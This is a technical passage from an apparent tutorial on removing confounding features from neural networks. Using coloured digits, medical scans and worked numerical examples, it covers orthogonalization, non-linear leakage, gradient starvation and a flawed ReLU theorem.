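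Suppose an archive has 1,000 scans for each combination of diagnosis (ill or healthy) and scanner (A or B). A training set could take 450 ill and 50 healthy scans from scanner A, and 50 ill and 450 healthy scans from scanner B. Guessing the diagnosis from the scanner alone would then be right for 90% of the training scans. A balanced test set could use 500 of the remaining scans from each combination. A second training set, with 250 scans from each combination, is the same size as the first but has no link between scanner and diagnosis. A network trained on it provides a realistic target, much as the greyscale network does for Colored MNIST.

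Resampling needs enough examples of every combination of feature and label. It would not have worked for the pooled brain scans that Lu and colleagues used, because the Alzheimer's study included nobody with HIV. Other characteristics may also differ along with the chosen feature. If the patients on scanner B are older, the resampled training set links age to the diagnosis too, and correcting for the scanner alone may not be enough.

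Shah and colleagues used a related design for age. They divided 10,015 images of skin lesions into five training stages, with younger patients in the early stages and older ones in the later stages. They held out a random 20% of each stage's images for testing. These test images have the same age distribution as the stage's training images, so, like the red validation 0s, they don't reveal whether the network relies on the confounding feature. Testing the network on earlier or later stages than the one it has just learned is more informative, because the patients' ages differ.

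### Current benchmarks

Older datasets are still widely used. In Waterbirds, photographs show land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and most training birds match their background. The background label can serve as X, so the dataset is suitable for testing online orthogonalization. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Most existing methods did poorly on the test data, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's new method improved on ordinary training, but the gains varied so much that success on one dataset is a poor predictor of success on another. It improved by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

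*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used Waterbirds and two other image collections, MetaShift and NICO++. An image generator made four new versions of each training picture with different backgrounds. The validation and test pictures stayed unchanged, which matters because generated backgrounds in the test pictures could have made the test easier for a network trained on similar ones.

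*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a wider range of features. It collects 124 misleading patterns from real questions about images and finds that 15 vision-language models, including the strongest at the time, frequently relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not trained on, but somewhat reduced overall performance. The benchmark helps find shortcuts that nobody had suspected, but a regression could correct for one only after someone had labelled it in the training data.

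### Checking the data before testing the method

A network does not always learn a planted correlation as a shortcut. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading correlations in audio data, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. Testing a correction on the fifth would have been uninformative, because there was no shortcut to remove. The uncorrected network therefore has to fail on the counterfactual test set before a corrected network's success on it can show that the correction works.

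Scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of networks given restricted inputs. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) trained some networks on greyscale digits and others on colour alone. The greyscale networks show how well a network can do using only shape, and the colour networks show how one that relies completely on colour would behave. If a model takes both text and images, one can remove the images at test time, as *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) did to expose models that judged answers by the text alone.

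*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news benchmark, used models that received only the metadata. If such a model does well, the benchmark needs scrutiny. The audit also lists duplicates shared between training and test data as a known source of inflated scores, and cites evidence that conclusions from a single split can reverse under a different split.

### A checklist

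- Count the images for each combination of X and label in the training, validation and test data.
- Look for duplicates across these sets. Two recoloured copies of the same digit count as duplicates.
- Record which category X marks, whether X has a constant column, and what the correction does at test time.
- Train a model on X alone, and another on data without X if possible.
- Confirm that the uncorrected network fails on the counterfactual test set.
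- Use separate counterfactual images for early stopping and tuning, and give every method the same ones.
- Test at more than one strength of correlation, including a partial one.
- Report the accuracy for each combination of X and label, with exact figures as well as plots.
- Repeat the experiment with different splits and different starting weights.

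## Where to place the correction, and what later layers can recover

The projection guarantees that features are orthogonal to the confounding feature only at the point in the network where it is applied. Weighted sums of the residual features remain orthogonal to it, but nearly every layer also applies a non-linear function, which can undo this.

After the projection, the red-channel filter in the eight-image batch outputs −2, 0, −1 and 3 for the red images and 0 for each of the others, so both groups average zero. Suppose the network passes these values to a sigmoid. The red images get 0.12, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.95, an average of 0.46, while the others all get 0.50. The sigmoid compresses large values more than small ones, so the 3 no longer balances the −2 and the −1.

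### Correcting predicted probabilities

Rügamer and colleagues judge a correction with an evaluation model, a second regression that predicts the first model's outputs from X alone. Its coefficients β measure the influence of X, and a successful correction makes them zero. If the outputs are probabilities, the evaluation model is a logistic regression. It fits h(Xβ) to the predictions ŷ, where h is the sigmoid, and at the best fit

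Xᵀ(ŷ − h(Xβ)) = 0.

This is the least-squares condition with h(Xβ) in place of a weighted sum. When β is zero, every entry of h(Xβ) equals h(0), which is 0.5 for the sigmoid. The predictions therefore have to satisfy Xᵀ(ŷ − 0.5) = 0. The paper's Lemma 3 achieves this by projecting after the sigmoid and adding the constant back:

ŷᶜ = (I − P)ŷ + h(0).

The lemma corrects a list of predictions but does not give a model that produces them. Working backwards to such a model can fail, because the corrected values need not be probabilities. If four red images have predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.7, and the formula gives 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and −0.1, the last of which a sigmoid cannot output.

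Corollary 4 therefore builds the condition into the fitting of the model. Let Z be the model's input features, γ its weights, y the labels and ℓ the loss. The corrected weights minimise

ℓ(y, h(Zγ)) subject to ‖X̃ᵀh(Zγ)‖² = 0,

where X̃ is X with every column centred. For a yes-or-no feature, the constraint means that the average predicted probability is the same in both groups. Because X is centred, the missing constant column causes no trouble here.

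To solve the problem, Rügamer and colleagues use a multiplier method that Platt and Barr published in 1987. Let A be the squared length in the constraint, which measures how far the current weights violate it. Each step does three things:

1. Compute A for the current weights.
2. Move γ a little in the direction that lowers ℓ + λA + (ζ/2)A², where ζ is a fixed damping factor, normally 1.
3. Increase λ in proportion to A.

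The multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty and keeps rising as long as the weights violate the constraint. Squaring the constraint lets one λ cover any number of confounding features. It also makes the penalty's gradient shrink along with the violation, so the confounding features' influence approaches zero but may not reach it.

Rügamer and colleagues compared the constrained fit with the ordinary projection on chest X-rays. They took 1,376 features per image from an existing network, reduced them to 111, and used these in a logistic regression to predict pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Without correction, the evaluation model's coefficient for age was 2.237. Projecting the features reduced it by about four-fifths, to 0.453, and the remaining effect came through the sigmoid. The constrained fit reduced it to −0.011. The constrained model also predicted slightly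 better than the uncorrected one, with an AUC 0.02 higher.

The method gave a similar result on census data. In an uncorrected model of who earns more than $50,000, being male multiplied the predicted odds by 2.9. After the constrained fit, sex had no measurable effect.

Both experiments corrected a single regression on fixed features. The output layer of a classifier has the same form, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, so the constraint could apply there too. The layers before it usually use ReLU, so applying the constraint to them needs a different argument.

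### A theorem about ReLU that fails

For ReLU, Rügamer and colleagues claim that the projection can come before the activation function. In Theorem 5, they consider a model that applies ReLU to a weighted sum of projected features, and claim that if the evaluation model fits ReLU(Xβ) to the outputs by least squares, the best β is zero. They extend the claim to convolutional layers in Corollary 7, where they recommend projecting a layer's output before its ReLU.

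The eight images contradict both results. Treat the red-channel filter's values as the output of a layer before its ReLU. The projection gives (−2, 0, −1, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), and ReLU turns this into (0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0). For a positive β, the evaluation model predicts β for each red image and 0 for the others, so its squared error is

3β² + (3 − β)².

The best coefficient is β = 0.75, the red images' new average, which reduces the error from 9 at β = 0 to its minimum of 6.75.

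This is the normal outcome for a yes-or-no feature. The residuals of the red images add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, some are positive and some negative. ReLU keeps the positive ones and sets the negative ones to zero, so the sum becomes positive. The coefficient can be zero only if the filter had the same value for every red image.

The mistake is in equation 30 of the proof, which splits a product of two vectors into positive and negative parts. Any number a equals h(a) − h(−a), where h is now ReLU. Multiplying out the product of two vectors a and b gives

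aᵀb = h(a)ᵀh(b) − h(−a)ᵀh(b) − h(a)ᵀh(−b) + h(−a)ᵀh(−b).

Equation 30 has plus signs throughout. With a = −1 and b = 1, the left side is −1 but the published right side is 1.

The signs matter because the proof then sets aᵀb to zero. If four non-negative terms add up to zero, each must be zero, and the theorem follows. With the correct signs, the terms can cancel instead. For the red-channel filter and β = 1, the first two terms have magnitude 3 and cancel, and the other two are zero. Corollary 7 relies on the same step, so its proof fails too. Rügamer and colleagues' institute, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists no erratum or revised version in its record of the paper.

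How much influence ReLU restores depends on how much the groups' residuals differ in spread. When a group's residuals average zero, their average after ReLU is half their average absolute value. For the red images, the average absolute value is (2 + 0 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, so the average after ReLU is 0.75. With a constant column in X, the stroke filter's residuals are (−1, 1, 0, 0) in both groups, so both average 0.25 after ReLU.

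Projecting before a non-linear layer can therefore still work well when the spreads are similar. In another of the paper's experiments, the projection corrected the features of movie descriptions before a recurrent layer with ReLU, and the corrected model's predictions had no detectable relation to the gender of the film's director or lead actor. This is evidence about one dataset, not a guarantee for every dataset like the theorem's.

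### Before or after the ReLU?

The red-digit experiment does not depend on the faulty theorem, because it applies the projection after the first convolution's ReLU. The features that reach the second convolution are therefore still orthogonal to the confounding feature, and so are that layer's weighted sums before they pass through its ReLU.

Projecting after the ReLU thus preserves the zero correlation for one more step, and is the better default. Its disadvantage is that it can turn the ReLU's many exact zeros into values that reveal the confounder. Suppose a filter's outputs after ReLU are (0, 0, 0, 4) for the red images and (0, 0, 2, 0) for the others. Zeros are equally common in both groups, so a zero doesn't reveal the colour. The projection subtracts each group's mean, which is 1 for the red images and 0.5 for the others, and gives (−1, −1, −1, 3) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). Every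 former zero is now −1 if the image is red and −0.5 if it is not.

A linear classifier with an intercept still cannot use this difference to beat a constant guess, but later layers are nonlinear, and two or three ReLU units are enough to detect whether a value lies in a narrow range around −1. During training, the group averages change from one batch to the next, which should make the difference less distinct but not remove it.

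### What a non-linear function can read

Non-linear leakage is information about X that survives or arises from a linear correction and that later layers can recover. For example, squaring the red-channel filter's residuals gives (4, 0, 1, 9) for the red images and 0 for all the others, which identifies three of the four red images. The remaining red image also gives 0, but only because its original value, 6, happened to equal the red average.

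A network can do this without a squaring operation. One unit can compute ReLU(r) from a residual r, and another can compute ReLU(−r). Their sum is the absolute value of r, which is (2, 0, 1, 3) for the red images. Max pooling is also sensitive to spread, because the largest of several values tends to be higher when the values vary more.

The coloured digits are especially prone to this kind of leakage. The red channel of a green or blue digit is all zeros, so a filter that uses only that channel gives the same response to every such image. Its response to red digits varies with the shape and position of the stroke. The projection aligns the average responses of the two groups, but the responses to red digits still vary and the others stay constant. Each filter has hundreds of positions, so a later layer would have many places to detect the difference.

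Experiments on larger networks have found the same pattern. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers on photographs whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird. They applied linear erasure at one layer during training and tested for the background with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's features. A non-linear probe could still read the background at that layer, and linear probes could read it again within two layers.

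Features can still contain information about an attribute when a probe fails to predict it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), neural-network probes predicted an attribute no better than chance from a set of features, but a support vector machine, another non-linear classifier, reached about 80% accuracy on the same features. The neural probes had failed because they were hard to train. Complete erasure requires the whole distribution of the features, including its spread and shape, to match across groups.

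Some methods aim for this stronger result. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection of the features that makes the groups' distributions similar. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less information for the main task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Training a network against an adversary that tries to detect the attribute has a similar weakness, since a new classifier trained afterwards may still detect it.

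### When the correction adds the information

Leakage can also make a correction worse than no correction. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the standard two-step procedure of regressing a confounding variable out of each feature and then training a model on the residuals. They used the target itself as the strongest possible confounding variable. That is artificial for most data, but it matches the red digits, whose colour and label have identical values.

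Removing everything the target predicts linearly made the target harder to predict with linear models, as expected, but often raised the accuracy of non-linear models. The counts for ten public datasets show this increase.

| Model trained on the residuals | Datasets with better predictions after the correction |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 7 of 10 |
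| Support vector machine with a non-linear kernel | 5 of 10 |

In one dataset, the task was to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. The correction raised a small decision tree's AUC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the corrected features were almost identical to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99. To find out why, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers before the correction, which destroyed any real relation to the target. The AUC was then 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it. The shuffled features contained no useful information about the target, so the correction must have added it.

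Hamdan and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a feature's distribution can have a different shape in each group, so subtracting the averages moves one group's values into a gap in the other's. The second is limited precision. A feature with only the values 0 and 1 takes four values after the correction, two for each group, and the tiny differences between them reveal the group. In a heart disease dataset, two such features let a decision tree shrink from 117 nodes to 5 while its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.99. Inside a network, the zeros that ReLU produces can reveal the group in the same way.

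In a more realistic example, a model diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from recordings of 126 people's speech. Its AUC was 0.71 without correction, 0.86 after correcting for age, sex, education and depression, and 0.91 after correcting for depression alone. With shuffled features, correcting for depression still gave 0.84, so the apparent improvement came at least largely from leakage rather than from a hidden signal of ADHD. A clinic using this model might diagnose ADHD in people who were depressed.

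Shuffling does not always detect leakage. In one simulation, the leakage depended on how the feature's distribution differed between the two groups, and shuffling across the whole dataset removed both. Shuffling only within each group preserved the difference and revealed the leakage. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitively rule out leakage.

Later researchers have accepted the warning. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023), an overview that shares several authors with the original study, covers confound leakage and the shuffling check. In 2025, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reported slightly better predictions of cognitive test scores with the correction than without it, and inferred that sex, age and education had leaked into the features. The inference is plausible because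 the data had many features and the confounders were strongly related to the test scores. But better predictions alone are weak evidence of leakage, because removing a confounder can also uncover a real signal it had masked.

These studies corrected fixed features once, whereas online orthogonalization corrects features that are still changing, so the size of the effect may differ. One can still apply the check to a network by taking the features of one layer, shuffling them, correcting them, and training a small non-linear classifier on the result.

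### Why some information about X has to remain

Colour and digit coincide in the red-digit training images, so if no classifier could recover the colour from a layer's features, none could recover the digit either, and the task would be impossible. If X has a constant column, the projection already removes the average differences between the digits, so later layers have to separate the digits non-linearly.

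A probe that predicts X from the corrected features of these images is therefore using either the colour or the shape of the digit, and we cannot tell which from the training data.

A weaker form of the problem exists whenever X and the label are correlated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that features that are useful for the task and completely independent of an attribute overall must still depend on it among examples with the same label. Useful features differ between the labels, and the labels are unevenly distributed across the attribute's groups, so the groups would differ overall without some compensating difference within each label.

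Even if a linear probe trained on all classes together can't read X after a correction, linear probes trained on one class at a time may still be able to. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compared methods that all met a strict limit on how well a linear probe could read the concept overall. When the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each class, most methods still leaked heavily on a dataset of short biographies.

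### Which layers to correct

The red-digit network has a single correction, after the first convolution. Correcting this early prevents later layers from receiving a linear colour signal, but the second convolution, max pooling and dense layer could still recover colour from differences in spread. Early features are also close to pixels, which are poorly suited to linear regression.

Correcting only the last hidden layer has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Only one weighted sum and a sigmoid follow the correction, so only the sigmoid can restore a linear effect of colour, as in the example at the start of this section. But the earlier layers can freely mix colour with shape in ways that a linear correction at the end does not remove.

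Correcting several layers may help because each ReLU turns some of the difference in spread into a difference in averages, which the next correction can subtract. Lu and colleagues suggest that a sequence of linear corrections may gradually remove non-linear effects in this way, and Shah and colleagues argue the same for R-MDN. The red-channel filter illustrates the process if each layer passes its values on.

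| Step | Red images | Other images | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First projection | −2, 0, −1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Second projection | −0.75, −0.75, −0.75, 2.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 2.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.56 |

The gap that reappears is smaller the second time, as the argument implies. But after the second projection, all four red images differ from the others, including the one that was indistinguishable after the first, so a non-linear function can now identify the colour perfectly. Stacking corrections can therefore reduce the linear effect while making the colour easier to identify non-linearly. Which effect dominates has to be tested by experiment.

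In small convolutional networks, correcting several layers has generally helped. Lu and colleagues tested MDN on their synthetic images, where an accuracy above 83.3% means the network is using the confounding feature. With batches of 1,000 images, correcting only the first fully connected layer gave an accuracy of 86.7% and a dcor² of 0.043. Correcting the convolutional layers as well gave 82.8% and 0.017.

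The benefit was smaller on photographs of faces, where the task was to predict gender and the confounding feature was skin shade. Adding a correction after the last convolutional layer lowered dcor² only from 0.08 to 0.07, a difference within the uncertainty of the estimates, and raised average accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

Shah and colleagues tried R-MDN at various places in a small convolutional network, running each placement 100 times. Dependence on the confounding feature was low wherever they put it, but accuracy varied with the placement. The best compromise was to correct after every convolutional layer and after the last hidden layer.

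The results were different for their transformer, which sorted the skin lesions from their age experiment into seven types. A transformer consists of repeated blocks, 12 in this network, each of which uses self-attention to combine information from different parts of the image. All three versions of R-MDN corrected the last hidden layer, and two of them also corrected every block.

| Layers corrected | dcor² | Accuracy |
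|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 71.0% |
| After self-attention in every block, and last hidden layer | 0.093 | 55.0% |
| End of every block, and last hidden layer | 0.074 | 52.9% |
| Last hidden layer only | 0.048 | 69.2% |

Twelve additional corrections reduced accuracy by 14 to 16 percentage points and left more dependence on age than the single correction did. dcor² varied considerably between the test sets for different age distributions, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06, so the exact order of its values is uncertain, but the loss of accuracy is much clearer.

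Shah and colleagues do not explain the result. Part of the reason may be that transformers normally add each block's input back to its output. If a correction changes only what self-attention produces, the uncorrected input can carry the age signal past it. Correcting the end of the block would avoid this. That version did have the lower dcor² of the two, but it was no more accurate. Some types of lesion are more common in older patients, so each correction also removes legitimate information that varies with age. Repeating that loss in every block could reduce accuracy.

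A reasonable starting point is to correct the last hidden layer in any network and, in a small convolutional network, to add corrections after the convolutions. In the red-digit network, this means two more corrections, one after the second convolution's ReLU and one after the dense layer's. Accuracy on the counterfactual validation images can then show whether each addition helps.

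## What the correction does to gradient descent

With online orthogonalization, the loss gradient that updates the earlier layers passes back through the projection, so the correction changes what those layers learn as well as what the later layers receive. On the red digits, it has to counter a strong bias towards colour, which ordinary training produces even though shape would classify the digits almost as well.

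### Why ordinary training settles on colour

Gradient descent tends to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Once a simple pattern fits the labels, little gradient remains for learning anything else, an effect called gradient starvation.

Starvation follows from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The gradient for a weight in the output layer is the prediction error times the weight's input feature, summed over the images. An untrained network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5 on every image, so every error is about 0.5. Once the network can give the right answer a probability of 0.99 from colour alone, the errors are 0.01. The gradient for the shape weights is then fifty times smaller, although shape is as informative as before.

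Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analysed a class in which every training example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify an example. Suppose one training example in ten has the second feature, and training stops once the network classifies examples with only the first feature with 99.99% confidence. Its confidence on an example with only the second feature will then be at most 72%. In an experiment on photographs, they made all the dogs brighter and all the cats darker. The trained network classified every modified test image correctly but only 43.2% of the unmodified ones, which is worse than guessing.

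*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. It also tests the explanation on Colored MNIST by penalising large outputs, which prevents the network from becoming very confident. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, because it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, on test images that showed only colour, which pointed to the wrong label. But it had also learned shape, as the starvation account predicts. The researchers tuned the penalty with access to the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

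The first evidence for simplicity bias came from artificial data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), scrambling the simplest feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the more complex ones made no difference. One of its datasets joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks ignored the photograph. The bias is strong but not absolute, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that do use the photograph.

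In 2023, Morwani, Batra and colleagues proved a more general result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on data whose features are independent of each other within each class. If a cut-off on a single feature separates the classes, and training converges, the network relies on that feature alone. It does not use any of the features that need a non-linear rule, no matter how many there are or how well they predict the class.

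### When do counterexamples help?

The red digits have no counterexamples in training, and recent work helps explain why this matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with two inputs. One always agrees with the label and has strength β_c. The other is misleading, has strength β_s, and agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The model favours the misleading input if

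β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The two sides are the sizes of the first gradients that the two weights receive, so the input whose weight gets the larger one dominates. If α is 0.9, the misleading input has to be at least 1.25 times as strong as the other to dominate. If α is 1, as for the red digits, it only has to be stronger.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a harder task. The label depends on whether two inputs are equal, which no linear rule can determine, while a third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Early on, the equality pattern grows at a similar rate but starts much smaller. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, the shortcut suppresses the equality pattern. If examples where the shortcut disagrees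 with the label are rare enough, accuracy on them approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the equality pattern if the shortcut were absent.

With more counterexamples, the useful pattern emerged later in the simulations. The network's units then split into one group for the shortcut and another for the useful pattern, so the network never fully unlearned the shortcut.

More training data can also move a network from colour to shape, but not in the red-digit experiment. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is

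(bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits account for the rule's mistakes. A crude colour rule is cheap to describe but costs something on every label it gets wrong, so a more complex shape rule becomes worthwhile once N is large enough. The researchers trained networks on variants of Colored MNIST with different amounts of data. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted ones.

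The colour rule makes no mistakes on the red digits, so its second term is zero for any N. On this account, no amount of similar data would make the network switch away from colour. More data can even do harm. When Marty and colleagues added watermarks that were hard to learn but more predictive than shape, the networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones.

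The optimizer also affects the order in which a network learns. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent in a simple linear network learns the components of the solution one at a time, strongest first, while an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimizer, learns them all at the same speed. This removes one form of simplicity bias but may not protect against shortcuts. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning can increase reliance on them.

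### The gradient behind the projection

Online orthogonalization intervenes by changing the gradient that reaches the layers before it. The residual features are R = (I − P)F, so a small change dF in the raw features changes them by (I − P)dF. Write G_R for the gradient of the loss with respect to R, with one row per image and one column per feature. The change in the loss is the sum of the entries of G_R, each multiplied by the matching entry of (I − P)dF. Because I − P is symmetric, one can move it from dF to G_R without changing the sum. The gradient with respect to the raw features is therefore

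G_F = (I − P)G_R.

The backward pass applies the same projection to the gradient that the forward pass applies to the features, because X is fixed and so P does not depend on the weights. Rügamer lists the need for a fixed X as a limitation, since it rules out projecting against features that the network is still learning.

It follows that XᵀG_F = 0. If X contains a constant column and a redness column, the gradients for each feature sum to zero over the red images and also over the others, so the gradient provides no signal to raise a feature on all the red images together. In the red-digit network, a ReLU just before the projection blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero, so these sums may no longer be zero in the convolution. Raising a feature's average on the red images still cannot lower the loss, because the projection subtracts that average.

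For the same reason, the loss does not discourage colour in the raw features. Adding any multiple of the redness column to a feature leaves R, the predictions and the loss unchanged. The first convolution can therefore finish training with filters that respond strongly to red, which becomes a problem if someone later switches the correction off. The penalty in the constrained fit for predicted probabilities does discourage colour in the raw features.

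### The first training step on eight digits

Suppose an untrained network gives every image in the eight-image batch (four red 0s, then four 9s) a probability of 0.5, and should output high values for 0s. The direction that lowers the loss is then proportional to

(1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1).

This label signal pushes the network to raise its output on the 0s and lower it on the 9s. Suppose for now that the residual features go straight into a weighted sum and a sigmoid. Each raw feature then receives the label signal, multiplied by that feature's output weight and projected. The part of the signal that remains after projection depends on the columns of X.

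| Columns of X | Signal for the 0s | Signal for the 9s |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Red | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Not red | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Constant and red | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Red, centred | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the projection includes a constant column, it cancels the signal completely because colour and label coincide. The output weights also receive no gradient, because the residual features average zero in both groups.

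In Rügamer and colleagues' experiment, X has only one column. If they used it without centring, half of the label signal reached the first convolution, which would have made learning much easier. But that half does not favour shape over colour. If X marks the red images, a filter for green and blue passes through the correction unchanged, and the signal strengthens it just as it strengthens a filter for the straight stroke of a 9. The corrected network's better test accuracy suggests that it learned something about shape, but it may still have relied partly on colour.

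A few counterexamples change the picture. Suppose one of the four red digits is a 9 and one of the four others is a 0. The label signal is then (1, 1, 1, −1) for the red images and (−1, −1, −1, 1) for the others. With a constant column in X, the projection turns these into

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5).

Each counterexample now has three times the influence of an ordinary image, so the two kinds have equal influence in total. If colour matched the label for 90% of the images of each colour, the ratio would be nine to one. At this first step, the correction works much like a method that gives rare combinations of colour and digit more weight, which it can do only if the training set contains some.

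### How non-linear layers restart learning

With a constant column and no counterexamples, learning depends on non-linear layers after the projection. A ReLU passes the gradient back only for images that give it a positive input, so images of the same class can receive different gradients. The projection subtracts the average gradient in each class but leaves these differences.

Take the stroke filter, whose residuals are the same for both digits, and suppose they feed a ReLU unit with a positive output weight.

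| | 0s | 9s |
|---|---|---|
| Residual feature | −1, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Signal passed back by the ReLU | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0 |
| Signal after the projection | −0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |

The step raises the highest value among the 0s and lowers the others, which spreads the 0s out. It does the opposite to the 9s and draws them together. After the ReLU, the 0s therefore have the higher average, which the output layer can use to separate the digits.

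Both shape and colour can supply such a difference. The red-channel filter already varies among the red 0s and is constant at zero for the 9s, so it has a head start over the stroke filter. The process that lets the network learn at all can therefore also increase non-linear leakage. The projection removes the easiest colour cue, and simplicity bias then favours the next easiest cue, whether or not that is shape.

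### If the coefficients count as constants

The projection appears in the backward pass only if the software differentiates through the correction coefficients B, which depend on the features. Automatic differentiation does this by default when the code solves for B in each batch. If the programmer has the software treat B as a constant instead, the forward pass stays the same, but the gradient at the raw features is G_R rather than (I − P)G_R, because R = F − XB.

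For the eight digits, the whole label signal then reaches the raw features. Suppose a step raises a feature by 0.1 on each red 0 and lowers it by 0.1 on each 9, which widens the gap between the averages by 0.2. In the next forward pass, the regression subtracts the wider gap. The predictions and the loss don't change, so the next step is the same. After 100 such steps, the gap has grown by 20.

In ordinary training, the falling loss would have slowed this growth, but here strengthening colour in the raw features never reduces the error, so the network keeps doing it. Real gradient steps change weights rather than features, so the growth would be less regular but in the same direction. During training the main danger is numerical error, because the residuals become small differences between large numbers. At prediction, even a slightly inaccurate coefficient could let a large colour signal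 through.

A programmer can check for this mistake by summing the gradient at the raw features over the red images. If X has a constant column and a redness column, the sum should be zero apart from rounding error. The check does not apply to versions that estimate the coefficients in other ways, such as P-MDN, which learns them through a penalty.

### The same functions, a different optimization problem

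Removing part of every feature would seem to limit what a network can learn. Rügamer's Lemma 3.2 states that it does not, for the semi-structured networks that the orthogonalization cell was designed for. These networks add an ordinary regression on X to the output of a neural network:

prediction = Xβ + Uγ,

where U holds the features of the last hidden layer. With the correction, the second term becomes (I − P)Uγ. If there are more examples than columns in X, both versions can produce exactly the same predictions.

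The proof splits U into PU and (I − P)U. PU is a linear function of X, so the regression can absorb it by changing β. In the eight-image batch, the stroke filter's values (2, 4, 3, 3, 5, 7, 6, 6) are the sum of 6 − 3 × redness and the residuals (−1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). The projection moves the first of these terms from the neural network to the regression, and the total stays the same.

The lemma does not cover the red-digit network, which has no separate regression on colour. In that network the projection discards 6 − 3 × redness, as it should if the aim is to hide colour. Later layers may still separate the digits another way, but the lemma does not guarantee it.

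Even where the lemma applies, it shows only which predictions are possible, not whether gradient descent will find them. Rügamer notes that the correction creates a different optimization problem. In Rügamer's benchmarks, networks corrected during training often predicted less accurately than networks corrected afterward.

### Optimization paths in a logistic regression

Rügamer and colleagues illustrate the change with a logistic regression that has only two weights, so they can draw the loss as a surface and training as a path across it. One of the two input features is correlated with a protected feature. They train the model with each of three methods, using small steps and a fixed number of iterations, and plot the path it takes. Below each path, they plot the correlation between the model's predictions and the protected feature.

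The ordinary projection changes the loss surface because it replaces the input features with their residuals. The constrained fit keeps the original features, and its penalty moves gradient descent towards weights that make the predictions uncorrelated with the protected feature. Only the constrained fit produces uncorrelated predictions, because the sigmoid reintroduces some correlation after the ordinary projection.

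### Training time

On the red digits, training until early stopping took an average of 1.08 minutes with the correction and 0.40 minutes without it. Rügamer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to additional iterations and little to computing the projection.

The training times also fit the explanation that colour is an easy cue to learn. If an epoch takes about as long in both networks, the uncorrected one stopped after at most about 37 of the 100 epochs allowed. That includes the 25-epoch wait for early stopping, so it would have reached its best validation loss within about a dozen epochs. Its training time also varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006 minutes, compared with 0.528 for the corrected network. The correction looks slow in this comparison partly because the uncorrected network finished early by learning to rely on colour.

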